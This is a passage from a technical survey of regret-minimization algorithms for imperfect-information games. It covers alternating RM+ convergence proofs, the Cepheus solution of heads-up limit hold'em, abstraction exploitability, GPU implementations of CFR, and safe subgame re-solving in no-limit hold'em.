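*Reward transformation* is another way to obtain convergence in game trees. The program adds a term to each player's payoff that rewards staying close to a reference strategy. The modified game has a single equilibrium, which the current strategies approach, and the program periodically updates the reference strategy so that this equilibrium approaches one of the original game. *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Regret Minimization via Adaptive Reward Transformation* (Ren, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proves a best-iterate rate of 1/√T in matrix games. It also proves that the latest strategies converge in both matrix games and game trees, but without a rate. *Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (Ren, Sun and colleagues, 2025) extends the convergence result to game trees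 in which players must give every action a small minimum probability.

### Why taking turns is sound

The equilibrium theorem adds up two regrets that come from the same pairs of strategies. With alternating updates, Player 1 computes regrets from the pair (xₜ, yₜ) and moves to xₜ₊₁. Player 2 then computes regrets from (xₜ₊₁, yₜ). The players' earnings no longer cancel, and an extra term remains:

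T × (gap of the average strategies) = R₁ + R₂ − Σₜ [ u(xₜ₊₁, yₜ) − u(xₜ, yₜ) ]

Here the gap is twice the exploitability, and Player 1's average is over x₂ to x_{T+1}. The sum on the right measures how much Player 1's updates improve the payoff against the strategy Player 2 has just played. With an arbitrary learning rule the sum could be very negative, so the gap could stay large even with small regrets for both players.

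Burch, Moravčík and Schmid proved in 2019 that this cannot happen with regret matching or RM+. Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?*, give an exact formula for RM+. Write r for Player 1's regrets in the round, Q for the totals before the update, Q′ for the totals after it, and S′ for the sum of the entries of Q′. Because xₜ earns exactly its own average payoff, the improvement is xₜ₊₁ · r, which equals Q′ · r / S′. The old totals are at right angles to r, so subtracting Q · r changes nothing:

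u(xₜ₊₁, yₜ) − u(xₜ, yₜ) = (Q′ − Q) · r / S′

An action's total rises when its regret is positive, and falls or stays at zero when its regret is negative, so every product on the right is at least zero. In the rock-paper-scissors example for RM+, the totals went from (0, 1, 0) to (2, 1, 1) with regrets of (2, 0, 1), so the improvement is (4 + 0 + 1)/4 = 5/4. Calculating the improvement directly gives the same result, since the old strategy loses 1 to scissors and the new one earns 1/4.

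The argument also applies to CFR. The exact formula that Zhang and colleagues use expresses the improvement in the whole game as a sum of local improvements, each weighted by the new strategy's own reach probability. None of these local improvements is negative, so alternating CFR and CFR+ keep the 1/√T guarantee.

### Why taking turns is fast

The formula shows that the improvement term can only help, but it doesn't show by how much. Li and Huang measured the effect on 47 matrix games, running RM+ with linear averaging for 20,000 iterations. In the typical game, alternating updates reached a gap about 40 times smaller than simultaneous updates did. Smaller regrets accounted for a factor of about 8, and the improvement term for a factor of about 4.

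A common explanation is that alternation works like prediction with a perfect guess, because Player 2 sees Player 1's next strategy. Li and Huang tested this with a rule that gives Player 2 the same information but uses it only as a guess and never adds it to the totals. The table divides each rule's final error by that of alternating RM+, so numbers above 1 are worse.

| Rule | 47 matrix games (median) | Kuhn poker | Leduc hold'em |
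|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous RM+ | 41 | 119 | 321 |
| Player 1's new strategy used only as a guess | 33 | 75 | about 1,500 |
| Simultaneous predictive RM+ | 0.13 | 0.07 | between 19 and 70 |
| RM+ with an extragradient-style step | 0.004 | 0.002 | between 19 and 70 |

The rule with the perfect guess was almost as slow as simultaneous RM+ in the matrix games. Its totals stay so small that Player 2's strategy jumps between pure actions, as in the example with millionths. When Li and Huang changed the payoffs by a relative 10⁻¹³, the strategies of alternating RM+ changed by at most 3 × 10⁻¹¹ over the whole run, but the rule with the perfect guess took a clearly different path in 33 of the 47 games. When half of the new information went into the totals, the typical error fell to 1.65 times that of alternating RM+.

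Predictive RM+ and the extragradient-style rule are optimistic for both players. They outperform alternating RM+ in most matrix games and in Kuhn poker but do much worse in Leduc hold'em. Their advantage therefore has a different source from alternation's, and the two can be combined. In the matrix games, alternating predictive RM+ typically had an error about 8,000 times smaller than that of simultaneous RM+.

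Li and Huang ruled out two further explanations for why alternation helps. The first is that it helps only because Player 2's information is somewhat newer. Slightly older information should then do little harm, but mixing 1% of Player 1's old strategy into what Player 2 sees made the error 2.6 times as large. The second is that alternation helps by damping the players' reactions, but adding 0.1% of extra damping made the error 1.7 times as large.

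They conclude that new information matters most and has to enter the totals, but they offer no theory that predicts the speed-up. The speed-up also varies. On three versions of liar's dice with about 8,000, 51,000 and 295,000 positions, alternation reduced the error by factors of only 8, 5 and 3.

### A proof of 1/T for alternating updates

Nguyen and colleagues solved this problem by changing the definition of regret. Player 2's strategy yₜ meets both xₜ and xₜ₊₁, so *alternating regret* compares twice what the best fixed action earns with what xₜ and xₜ₊₁ earn together. When the two players' alternating regrets are added, the payoffs cancel again, except for a term that depends only on the first and last iterations. An alternating version of the RVU condition then gives a rate of 1/T by the same steps as before.

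The half-prediction version of RM+, which adds only half of the guessed regrets, satisfies this condition. Its totals can still shrink, but Nguyen and colleagues found a related quantity that cannot:

‖Qₜ‖² − ½ ‖Qₜ − Qₜ₋₁‖²

The quantity replaces the squared length in the proof, so the program does not need the extra calculation that keeps the length from falling. In every matrix game, the average iterate of alternating half-prediction RM+ converges at a rate of 1/T and its best iterate at a rate of 1/√T. Its latest strategies converge to a single equilibrium even if the game has many. Nguyen and colleagues prove the same results for the never-shrinking method with alternating updates.

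No fixed share of the guess other than one half satisfies the condition for all payoff sequences. If the share is larger, an opponent can make the totals shrink by a constant factor while the strategies keep cycling. If it is smaller, an opponent can force alternating regret of order √T in a game with enough actions. The condition is sufficient for the 1/T rate but not necessary, so this does not prove that other shares are slower in self-play, though numerical tests suggest that some are. In a game with 177,702 actions per player, a share of one third converged at about 1/√T on average, and its latest strategies were still oscillating widely after a billion iterations. A share of one half reached the limit of numerical precision in the same game.

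Alternation can also decide whether the latest strategies converge at all. Nguyen and colleagues took rock-paper-scissors and added a fourth action that loses 4 to rock and 3 to each of the others:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Fourth action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Fourth action | −4 | −3 | −3 | 0 |

In equilibrium, both players choose rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. If they start with equal probability on all four actions, rock looks slightly better than paper and scissors, and half-prediction RM+ plays (0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0) next. With simultaneous updates, both players always have the same strategy and never converge to the equilibrium. In the long run, the exploitability of their latest strategies stays above about 0.29. If the players take turns updating, the same rule converges to the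 equilibrium from the same start.

Nguyen and colleagues' proofs cover only matrix games, so the evidence for half-prediction inside CFR comes from their benchmark tests. These tests compared how many iterations half-prediction and PCFR+ needed to reach exploitability targets of 10⁻³, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹. In the 33 comparisons where at least one of the two reached the target, half-prediction needed fewer iterations in 20, more in 6, and about the same number in 7. The clearest exception was Battleship, where it needed about two to three times as many as PCFR+.

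### What lacks a proof

As of November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues knew of no general guarantee for predictive RM+ with alternating updates, even in matrix games, for its average, best or latest strategies. Yet PCFR+ with alternating updates is the equilibrium solver in Obscuro, the first program to beat the best humans at Fog of War chess, a form of chess with hidden information. Hait and co-authors proved in 2025 that an opponent who chooses payoffs freely can force predictive RM+ to have alternating regret of order √T. A proof of 1/T convergence would therefore have to use the fact that the payoffs come from another learner.

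For plain RM+ with alternating updates, the best proved rate is still 1/√T. Other rules have faster guarantees under alternation. *Logarithmic Regret for Alternating Mirror Descent* (Nan and Kroer, 2026) proves a rate of log T/T for a family of rules that includes Hedge. *Minimax Alternating Regret for the Experts Problem and Online Convex Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) corrects Hedge's probabilities so that alternating regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions, not with T, which gives a 1/T rate. Unlike regret matching, both rules need a step size.

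In game trees, Zhang and colleagues' theorem still depends on its assumption about the equilibrium, and the proofs for half-prediction do not yet extend to CFR. Programs also converge faster than the theorems guarantee. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the latest strategies of the never-shrinking method and of adaptive gradient descent approached equilibrium exponentially fast, including in Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em. An exponential rate has been proved for a never-shrinking method with extragradient steps, but only under an extra condition on the length of the regret vector.

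## How heads-up limit hold'em was solved

A single pass of plain CFR through limit hold'em would take about ten years, so researchers first ran the algorithm on smaller games that resemble it, called *abstractions*. In card abstraction, the program treats similar hands as identical, solves the resulting game, and uses the solution to play the real game.

### The 2007 experiment

Zinkevich and colleagues kept all the betting of the full game and shrank it only by grouping hands, which they ranked by *hand strength squared*. A hand's strength after the last card is its probability of beating an unknown opposing hand, with a tie counting as half a win. Before the last card, the program averages the square of this strength over every way the remaining cards could fall. Squaring favours hands whose final strength is uncertain. A hand that will certainly end up with a strength of 1/2 scores 1/4,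 while a hand that will be unbeatable half the time and worthless otherwise scores 1/2. The second hand is better to hold because the player will know after the last card whether to bet or fold.

Before the flop, Zinkevich and colleagues split all starting hands into ten groups of equal size, often called *buckets*. They split each group into ten again on the flop, the turn and the river. By the river, four numbers from 1 to 10 describe a player's hand, which gives 10,000 possible holdings. Later groups only subdivide earlier ones, so the reduced game has perfect recall and CFR's guarantee applies to it. Grouping the hands cut the game from 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states to 1.65 × 10¹², and from 3.19 × 10¹⁴ information sets to 57.3 million.

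They solved this game with chance sampling. Each iteration drew one sequence of groups for each player and visited 18,496 states. After 200 million iterations the program had visited each state only about twice on average, yet its strategy was already exploitable for less than 13 mbb/g within the small game. Two billion iterations took less than 14 days on four processors and brought the figure down to 2.2 mbb/g. (The paper counts in millibets, thousandths of the bet size in the first two rounds. In limit hold'em that bet equals the big blind, so a millibet is one mbb.)

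They also solved three smaller abstractions and played the strategies against each other in the full game. To reduce the effect of luck, they dealt the same cards twice with the seats swapped. The match results are accurate to about 2 mbb/g.

| Groups per round | States (billions) | Iterations (millions) | Computing time | Exploitability within the small game (mbb/g) | Result against the ten-group strategy (mbb/g) |
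|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.45 | 100 | 33 hours | 3.4 | −20 |
| 6 | 27.7 | 200 | 75 hours | 3.1 | −14 |
| 8 | 276 | 750 | 261 hours | 2.7 | −6 |
| 10 | 1,646 | 2,000 | 326 hours on four processors | 2.2 | |

Each strategy beat every strategy from a smaller abstraction. Strategies from larger abstractions also won more against outside opponents. Against S2298, an earlier program that used five groups per round, the five-group strategy won 17 mbb/g and the ten-group strategy won 36 mbb/g. The number of iterations needed for a given accuracy grew only in proportion to the number of information sets, so more computing power would directly allow finer abstractions.

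### Exploitability outside the small game

The exploitability of 2.2 mbb/g is measured against an opponent who also sees only group numbers. A real opponent can tell apart the hands within a group, and Zinkevich and colleagues warned that such an opponent might win much more.

Kuhn poker shows how large the difference can be. If the jack and queen are merged into a single "low" card for both players, one equilibrium is for Player 1 always to pass and for Player 2 to bet only with the king. Both players fold a low card to a bet and call with the king. Player 2 gains nothing by bluffing with a low card, because the bluff earns one extra chip on average when Player 1's card is also low and loses one extra chip when it is the king, and the two cases are equally likely. These strategies have zero exploitability within the merged game.

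In the real game, Player 2 can bluff with only the jack. Against a queen, the bluff turns a loss of one chip into a gain of one. Against a king, it loses one extra chip. Player 2's average result with the jack rises from −1 to −1/2, and Player 2 holds the jack in a third of all hands, so Player 1's average falls from 0 to −1/6. An equilibrium strategy would lose only 1/18, so Player 1's strategy is exploitable for 1/9 of a chip. Running more iterations on the merged game would not reduce this loss.

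### A best response in the full game

For hold'em, nobody could measure this loss until 2011, when Johanson and colleagues found a way to calculate an exact best response without visiting every state. They made four changes to the ordinary calculation:

- The program walks through the public events only, meaning the bets and the board cards. At each point it carries a list of the opponent's reach probabilities, one for each of up to 1,326 private hands. The opponent cannot see the responding player's cards, so the same list serves for all of that player's possible hands. The program therefore looks up the opponent's strategy far less often, which made it an estimated 110 times faster.
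- At a showdown, the program sorts the hands by strength and uses running totals, as in public chance sampling. The two players cannot hold the same card, so it subtracts the opposing hands that contain either of the player's cards, then adds back the one that contains both. This step is 7.7 times faster than comparing every pair of hands.
- Positions that differ only by a relabelling of suits have the same value, so the program examines one of each kind. This makes the public tree 21.5 times smaller.
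- The calculation splits at the flop into 24,570 independent parts of about 4.5 minutes each.

The whole calculation takes 76 days on one processor, or just over a day on 72. Johanson and colleagues applied it to programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, with the developers' cooperation.

| Program | Result against Rockhopper (mbb/g) | Exploitability (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean, first version | −3 | 135 |
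| Hyperborean, second version | −1 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| Rockhopper, ranked first | | 300 |
| GS6 | −37 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |

Professionals aim to win at least 50 mbb/g from weaker opponents, so even the best of these programs was far from equilibrium. Match results had given little sign of this. Rockhopper narrowly beat both versions of Hyperborean, although it was more than twice as exploitable. An opponent could win the full amounts only by knowing a program's whole strategy in advance, which Johanson and colleagues thought unlikely in practice.

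The University of Alberta group that developed CFR also used it to build two programs in 2007. Both were exploitable for more than 270 mbb/g in the full game, over a hundred times the ten-group strategy's exploitability within its own abstraction.

### Why a finer abstraction can be worse

Telling more hands apart can, counterintuitively, make a strategy more exploitable. In 2009, Waugh and co-authors found examples in a small poker game, where some abstractions kept every distinction made by a coarser one and added others, yet produced far more exploitable strategies.

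*Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) states the theorem that if one player's hands are merged into groups and the opponent's are all kept distinct, refining the groups never makes the first player's equilibrium strategy more exploitable. The theorem fails if the opponent's hands are merged too, which is how poker programs usually computed their strategies. The strategy is then trained against an opponent who cannot tell some hands apart, and finer groups can help it rely on weaknesses that real opponents do not have.

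Johanson and colleagues looked for the same effect in limit hold'em. They tried four ways of grouping hands and increased the number of groups in each. Exploitability fell every time, although by less as the abstractions grew. They concluded that the effect was not common in abstractions of this type and size.

They found two other signs that solving the small game was the wrong goal. When they ran CFR for billions of iterations on a fixed abstraction, exploitability in the full game fell quickly and then rose slowly, even as the strategy kept improving within the abstraction. This resembles overfitting in machine learning, where a model keeps improving on its training data but gets worse on new data. They also paid the winner of each hand a 4% bonus during the computation. The resulting strategy solved a game with different payoffs, but it was less exploitable in the real game, at 261 mbb/g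 compared with 267 without the bonus. They suggested that the change might mask some of the errors caused by merging hands.

In 2012, the Alberta group kept the abstraction from its 2011 program but used a method called CFR-BR to search for the abstract strategy with the lowest exploitability in the full game. Exploitability fell from 106 to 37 mbb/g.

The same change helps in merged Kuhn poker. If Player 1 still cannot tell a jack from a queen but Player 2 sees every card, Player 1 does best by always passing first and then calling a bet with a low card one time in three. Player 2's jack then earns the same from bluffing as from passing. Player 1 loses 1/9 of a chip per hand instead of 1/6, which halves the exploitability to 1/18. The remaining 1/18 comes from merging the two cards.

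Many poker programs saved more memory by having players forget which groups their hands were in on earlier rounds. The programs could then use that memory to divide river hands more finely. These *imperfect-recall* abstractions worked well in practice, but CFR's proof does not cover them. Fu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall*, trace the loss in the usual methods to the discarded history. Two hands can have the same prospects on the turn even though one was strong on the flop and the other was weak. Their alternative keeps the history and produced better strategies in hold'em-style test games. Exact best response can still be used to judge such groupings, as *Abstraction Agent* (2026) does in the unmerged game.

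### Storing the full game

Before Cepheus, the strategy closest to an equilibrium came from CFR-BR and was still exploitable for 37 mbb/g. Cepheus, which Bowling and colleagues announced in 2015, avoided lossy abstraction by merging only hands that are strategically identical because they differ by a relabelling of suits. The ace and king of hearts, for example, play the same before the flop as the ace and king of spades. This reduces the 1,326 starting hands to 169 and the 22,100 flops to 1,755. The game still has 1.38 × 10¹³ information sets, about 360 times as many as the largest simplified version of hold'em solved with CFR by 2012.

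Storing CFR's regrets and average-strategy weights for the whole game at four bytes each would take 262 tebibytes, or about 288 terabytes (TB). The cluster that ran the computation had 200 machines, each with 32 GB of memory and a 1 TB disk. The disks held about 200 TB in total, so the data would not fit without compression.

Tammelin and colleagues describe how the program compressed its data. It calculated with ordinary floating-point numbers, but before storing a value it multiplied the value by a scaling factor and dropped everything after the decimal point. The resulting integers are less precise but compress better. To make them more predictable, the program sorted the boards by how many suits could still make a flush and then by card rank, and the private hands by their average chance of winning. Neighbouring hands in this order tend to have similar regrets, so the program predicted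 each value from earlier ones and stored only the prediction error. Small errors compress much better than the values themselves. Compression shrank the regrets by a factor of about 13 and the average strategy by a factor of about 28.

The scaling factor had to be chosen carefully, because too large a factor means storing more detail than the solution needs, while too small a factor slows convergence. In tests on Rhode Island hold'em, the smaller game that linear programming had solved in 2005, runs with the four smallest factors did not reach an exploitability of 1 mbb/g within 2,000 iterations. Too small a factor can even increase memory use, because the slower run needs more iterations and its regrets grow larger.

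Compression works better with CFR+ than with sampling. CFR+ makes full passes, so the program reads every stored value in order, updates it and writes it back. A sampled iteration would need scattered values and have to unpack a whole block of data to reach each one. Each machine unpacked only the piece it was working on and reused the space of old blocks for new ones. It also fetched data from the disk in advance, so using disks instead of memory accounted for only about 5% of the running time.

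### Splitting the tree among 200 machines

The program cut the game tree after the flop betting. The betting can reach that point in 63 ways, and there are 1,755 distinct flops, so the cut produced 63 × 1,755 = 110,565 subgames. One machine handled the *trunk*, the part of the game before the cut, and the other 199 shared the subgames.

In each iteration, the trunk machine calculated how likely each player was to reach each subgame with each private hand, and sent these probabilities to the other machines. They updated the regrets in their subgames and returned the counterfactual values, which the trunk machine used to update the earlier decisions. A subgame needs at most 2,352 probabilities, one for each of the 1,176 hands that each player could hold. Each iteration therefore sent only a few gigabytes over the network, although the machines were processing about 11 terabytes of regrets.

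The run took 1,579 iterations, averaging 61 minutes each, and lasted 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores (900 core-years). It would have been shorter if Bowling and colleagues had not also computed an average strategy, which they discarded after finding it more exploitable than the current one. The bound for plain CFR guarantees the accuracy they reached only after about 10³⁸ iterations.

### The result and the dealer's advantage

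The final strategy is exploitable for 0.986 mbb/g. Bowling and colleagues measured this with the 2011 best-response calculation, which they had checked on small games and against independent calculations for simple strategies. They used the current strategy, which no theorem covered, but the measurement does not depend on any theorem about CFR+.

The same calculation proves that the dealer has the advantage in heads-up hold'em, as poker players had long believed. The dealer acts first before the flop and last in every later round. When Cepheus is the dealer, it wins 87.7 mbb/g against a best response, so the value of the game to the dealer is at least that much. When Cepheus is in the other seat, a best response wins 89.7 mbb/g as the dealer, so the value is at most that much. The gap between these bounds, about 2 mbb/g, is by definition twice the exploitability.

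Cepheus also bears on questions that players had argued about, such as whether the dealer should ever *limp*, which means to call on the first action instead of raising. Cepheus limps 0.06% of the time, and never more than 0.5% of the time with any hand. Some strong players like to make the last allowed raise before the flop when they are the dealer, but Cepheus almost never does, even with two aces. When it is not the dealer, it folds fewer hands to a raise than most people do. Cepheus plays one near-equilibrium strategy, and others may play differently.

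### What "essentially weakly solved" means

Victor Allis distinguished three senses in which a game can be solved. A game is *ultra-weakly* solved if its value from the starting position is known, and *weakly* solved if there is also a practical strategy that secures this value from the start. It is *strongly* solved if there is such a strategy for every legal position. The last sense does not apply to poker, because the value of a position in the middle of a hand depends on which hidden cards each player is likely to hold, which in turn depends on how they played earlier.

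Cepheus does not quite reach the value of the game, so Bowling and colleagues added the word "essentially". They count a game as essentially weakly solved if a lifetime of play is not enough to tell the strategy from a perfect one with 95% confidence. Imagine an opponent who plays a perfect best response for 70 years, 12 hours every day, at 200 hands an hour. That makes

N = 200 × 12 × 365 × 70 = 61,320,000 hands

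The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the average over N hands has a standard deviation of 5/√N, or 0.00064 big blinds. A normally distributed quantity falls more than 1.64 standard deviations below its mean one time in twenty. The opponent therefore has at least a 5% chance of finishing behind after a lifetime of perfect play if the strategy's exploitability is at most

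1.64 × 5/√N ≈ 0.00105 big blinds = 1.05 mbb/g

Bowling and colleagues rounded the threshold to 1 mbb/g. At 0.986 mbb/g, the perfect opponent would finish behind about 6% of the time.

The threshold is a convention based on human lifespans, and the strategy remains slightly beatable. If two such opponents pooled their results, the threshold would fall to 0.74 mbb/g, and they could expect to detect Cepheus's imperfection. The exact value of the game is known only to lie between the two bounds, and the result does not cover hold'em with more players or unrestricted bet sizes.

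The equilibrium strategy limits its own losses but does not adjust to an opponent's mistakes, so a program that adapts to a weak player could win more from that player.

### Matches against Cepheus

Bowling and colleagues tested earlier University of Alberta programs against a nearly perfect opponent. Each match had a million pairs of hands, and the losses are accurate to within 3 mbb/g.

| Program | Year | Exploitability (mbb/g) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb/g) |
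|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean | 2007 | 298 | 27 |
| Polaris | 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean | 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean | 2010 | 135 | 11 |
| Hyperborean | 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR | 2012 | 37 | 9 |

The programs in the table lost little to Cepheus, and their losses were only loosely related to their exploitability. Polaris narrowly beat a team of professionals in 2008, even though a best response would have won 235 mbb/g against it. The 2009 program solved a very fine abstraction in separate fragments, a method with no guarantee. It did better against Cepheus than its predecessors, but its exploitability nearly doubled. CFR-BR was about a third as exploitable as the 2011 program but did no better against Cepheus. Even a match of 100,000 hands has a margin of error of 31 mbb/g, which is more than any program in the table lost to Cepheus.

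After the first paper appeared, the public could play Cepheus online. Over two years, visitors played 3.56 million hands and lost 170 mbb/g on average, but many were casual players who did not finish a match. To separate skill from luck, Bowling and colleagues took the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands and split each player's hands in half, using the first half to rank the players and the second to measure their results. The weakest fifth lost 225 mbb/g and the strongest fifth lost 87, still well above the 50 that professionals aim to win from weaker opponents. The Computer Poker Research Group at Alberta has released the CFR+ code behind Cepheus under an open-source licence.

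### Full passes on graphics processors

Cepheus ran on ordinary processors. A graphics processor (GPU) can apply the same operation to thousands of numbers at once, but for years GPUs were hard to use for CFR. A pass through a game tree consists of millions of tiny steps, each of which depends on earlier ones and reads from a different place in memory. A GPU that starts each step separately spends most of its time starting steps rather than doing the calculations.

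Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, rewrote a pass as multiplications of sparse matrices, which GPUs handle well. Each level of the tree becomes a matrix, and multiplying by it moves all the probabilities down a level, or all the values up a level, in one operation. They compared their program on a GPU with OpenSpiel, a widely used library of games and algorithms, on an ordinary processor. Their program was about 360 times slower in Kuhn poker, where almost nothing can be done in parallel, but about 4,100 times as fast as OpenSpiel's C++ code in a version of Battleship with 52 million positions. They acknowledge that comparing programs on such different hardware is not entirely fair.

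Li and Huang (2026), in *GPU-CFR*, took advantage of the shape of the tree, the information sets and the order of the operations staying the same from one iteration to the next, while only the numbers change. Their program lays the game out once in flat lists and groups the work by level. It then records the sequence of GPU operations, so that a single command can replay an entire iteration. On the same GPU, it was 30 to 80 times as fast per iteration as Kim and Sandholm's program in eight test games. Most of the gain came from the new layout. Running on eight processor threads without a GPU, the program was still faster than Kim and Sandholm's GPU version in all eight games.

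They also compared it with LiteEFG, a fast single-threaded C++ solver. The GPU program was 14 to 258 times as fast as LiteEFG in the four largest of the eight games, but LiteEFG was 14 times as fast in Kuhn poker. The advantage over the earlier GPU program also depends on the shape of the tree. In a Libratus endgame with 36 million positions, most of them the ends of hands, Li and Huang's program took 14 seconds to run 1,000 iterations and Kim and Sandholm's took 12.

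None of this makes it possible to solve a larger game. Li and Huang's program uses about 570 bytes of memory for every position in the tree. Limit hold'em has more than 10¹⁶ positions even after merging equivalent suits, so the same layout would need millions of terabytes. Cepheus avoided this by storing numbers only for information sets and working through one piece of the tree at a time. Kim and Sandholm suggest combining the approaches by putting a GPU in each machine that handles subgames.

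The new programs can quickly solve moderately large games many times. Researchers can test a new update rule in seconds, and a poker program can solve part of a hand while the opponent waits. *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) reports iterations of 47 to 54 milliseconds for no-limit hold'em after the flop, on a desktop machine with one GPU and five processor threads. That is a little over three times as fast as a single thread, and it allows dozens to hundreds of iterations in the few seconds a player has to decide.

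## No-limit hold'em: re-solving parts of the game during play

Cepheus solved limit hold'em by storing numbers for every information set. No-limit hold'em has far too many for that, because players choose the size of their bets. In the version researchers use, the blinds are $50 and $100, and each player starts every hand with $20,000, or 200 big blinds. The dealer can open by folding, calling or raising to any whole number of dollars from $200 to $20,000, which makes 19,801 possible raises. A re-raise must add at least as much as the raise before it, but there are still about 97 million ways to make the first two raises. The whole game has about 6 × 10¹⁶¹ information sets, so no computer could pass through it even once.

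The programs that first beat professionals at no-limit hold'em did only part of their computation in advance. During a hand they used *re-solving*, which means computing a new strategy for the rest of the hand. Hidden cards make this difficult.

### Bet-size abstraction

Before 2017, the leading programs relied on abstraction alone. *Bet-size abstraction* keeps only a few bet sizes, such as half the pot, the full pot and all-in (every remaining chip), and the program solves the resulting smaller game in advance. When an opponent bets some other amount, the program rounds it to one of those sizes. Rounding $101 to $100 does little harm, but rounding $150 to $100 or $200 can be expensive.

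Suppose an opponent bluffs on the river with a hand that can win only if the program folds. If the bet is b times the pot, the program should call with probability 1/(1 + b), so that the bluff earns nothing on average. It should therefore call two-thirds of the time against a half-pot bet, four-sevenths against a three-quarter-pot bet, and half against a full-pot bet. If the program rounds a three-quarter-pot bet up to the full pot, it calls too rarely, and each bluff earns an average of 1/2 × 1 − 1/2 × 3/4 = 1/8 of the pot. If it rounds the bet down to half the pot, it calls too often, and the opponent earns more with strong hands.

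Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, measured how exploitable a player becomes by rounding an opponent's bets. They used a version of no-limit hold'em that ends after the flop betting, in which one player could bet a half, three-quarters or all of the pot. The other had a strategy for a game without the three-quarter bet, and rounded that bet to one of the other two sizes by the best method then known. That strategy was exploitable for 1,465 mbb/g, almost twice what a player loses by folding every hand of hold'em.

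An exact best response is out of reach in the full no-limit game. Researchers use *local best response* (LBR) instead, which Lisý and Bowling introduced in 2017. LBR needs access to the program's action probabilities. From these it works out how likely the program is to hold each hand, then picks the best of a few actions on the assumption that nobody will bet again. Whatever LBR wins is a lower bound on the program's exploitability. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *DeepStack*, ran it against leading programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition:

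| Program | Largest loss to LBR (mbb/g) |
|---|---|
| Hyperborean (2014) | 4,675 |
| Slumbot (2016) | 4,020 |
| Act1 (2016) | 3,302 |
| Folding every hand | 750 |

These programs merged hands as well as bet sizes. To separate the two effects, Moravčík and colleagues also computed a strategy that kept every hand distinct but allowed only folding, calling, pot-sized bets and all-in bets. Even with stacks of 100 big blinds, this took about 14 processor-years and almost 2 terabytes of memory. LBR lost more than 400 mbb/g to this strategy when it used only the same bets, but won 2,403 mbb/g when it used other bet sizes.

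### Why part of the game cannot be solved alone

Brown and Sandholm use a coin game to show why a program cannot remedy this just by waiting until the opponent bets and then solving the rest of the hand with the exact amount. Solving only the rest of the game works in chess but fails when information is hidden.

A coin lands heads or tails with equal probability, and only Player 1 sees it. Player 1 can then sell the coin or play on. Selling earns Player 1 $0.50 on average if the coin shows heads and loses $0.50 on average if it shows tails. If Player 1 plays on, Player 2 guesses the side, and Player 1 loses $1 if the guess is right and wins $1 if it is wrong.

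If Player 2 always guesses heads, Player 1 sells with heads and plays on with tails, for an average of (0.50 + 1)/2 = $0.75. If Player 2 always guesses tails, Player 1 plays on with heads and sells with tails, for an average of $0.25. Player 2's best plan is to guess heads a quarter of the time. Playing on is then worth $0.50 with heads and −$0.50 with tails, the same as selling, and Player 1 averages zero.

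If we swap the selling prices, so that tails is worth more than heads, Player 2 should guess heads three-quarters of the time. The part of the game where Player 2 guesses has not changed, but the right strategy there depends on what Player 1 could have earned by selling, even though Player 1 did not sell.

### Safe re-solving

Suppose Player 2 has a rough precomputed strategy, which Brown and Sandholm call a *blueprint*. Under it, Player 2 guesses heads half the time and tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise forfeits, which also gives Player 1 $1. In the blueprint, Player 1 plays on three-quarters of the time when the coin lands heads and half the time when it lands tails.

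*Unsafe* re-solving assumes that Player 1 followed the blueprint. Under that assumption, the coin shows heads with probability 0.75/(0.75 + 0.5) = 60%, so Player 2 always guesses heads. Player 1 can exploit this to earn $0.75, more than the $0.50 that a best response earns against the blueprint.

Burch, Johanson and Bowling published a safe method in 2014. They wanted to save memory by deleting parts of a strategy and rebuilding them when needed. It has three steps:

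1. The program carries over two lists from earlier play. One gives its own reach probability for each hand it could hold. The other gives, for each hand the opponent could hold, the most that the opponent could win from this point on against the old strategy.
2. The program builds an enlarged game. The deal gives the opponent a hand at random, in proportion to the chance that the cards and the program's own play lead to this point with that hand. The opponent then has an added choice: stop and collect the listed value for the hand, or play on.
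3. The program solves the enlarged game, usually with more hands and bet sizes than the blueprint distinguished. It keeps its own half of the solution and throws away the opponent's.

The guarantee follows from the added choice. The opponent can secure the average of the listed values by always stopping, and the program can hold the opponent to that average by playing the old strategy, so this average is the value of the enlarged game. If the new strategy let some hand win more than its listed value, the opponent could play on with that hand, stop with all the others, and win more than the value of the game, which is impossible against an equilibrium strategy. Every hand therefore wins at most what it could have won before, and the new strategy is no more exploitable than the old one. This holds however the opponent has played.

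In the coin game, the listed values are $0 for heads and $0.50 for tails. If Player 2 guesses heads with probability q and never forfeits, playing on is worth 1 − 2q to Player 1 with heads and 2q − 1 with tails, so any q from 1/2 to 3/4 satisfies both limits. The blueprint is also a valid solution, so safe re-solving may not improve on it.

Later methods choose better among the safe strategies. *Maxmargin* re-solving, from 2016, maximises the smallest gap between a hand's listed value and its new value. Brown and Sandholm add an allowance for the opponent's earlier mistakes. Against the blueprint, a player who plays on with heads gives up the $0.50 they could get by selling. Player 2 can therefore let heads win up to $0.50 here without making playing on worthwhile, and can guard more closely against tails.

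| Method | Probability of guessing heads | Player 1's best average |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 1/2 | $0.50 |
| Unsafe re-solving | 1 | $0.75 |
| Safe re-solving | 1/2 to 3/4 | $0.25 to $0.50 |
| Maxmargin | 5/8 | $0.375 |
| Maxmargin with the allowance | 1/2 | $0.25 |
| Safe re-solving with exact equilibrium values | 1/4 | $0 |

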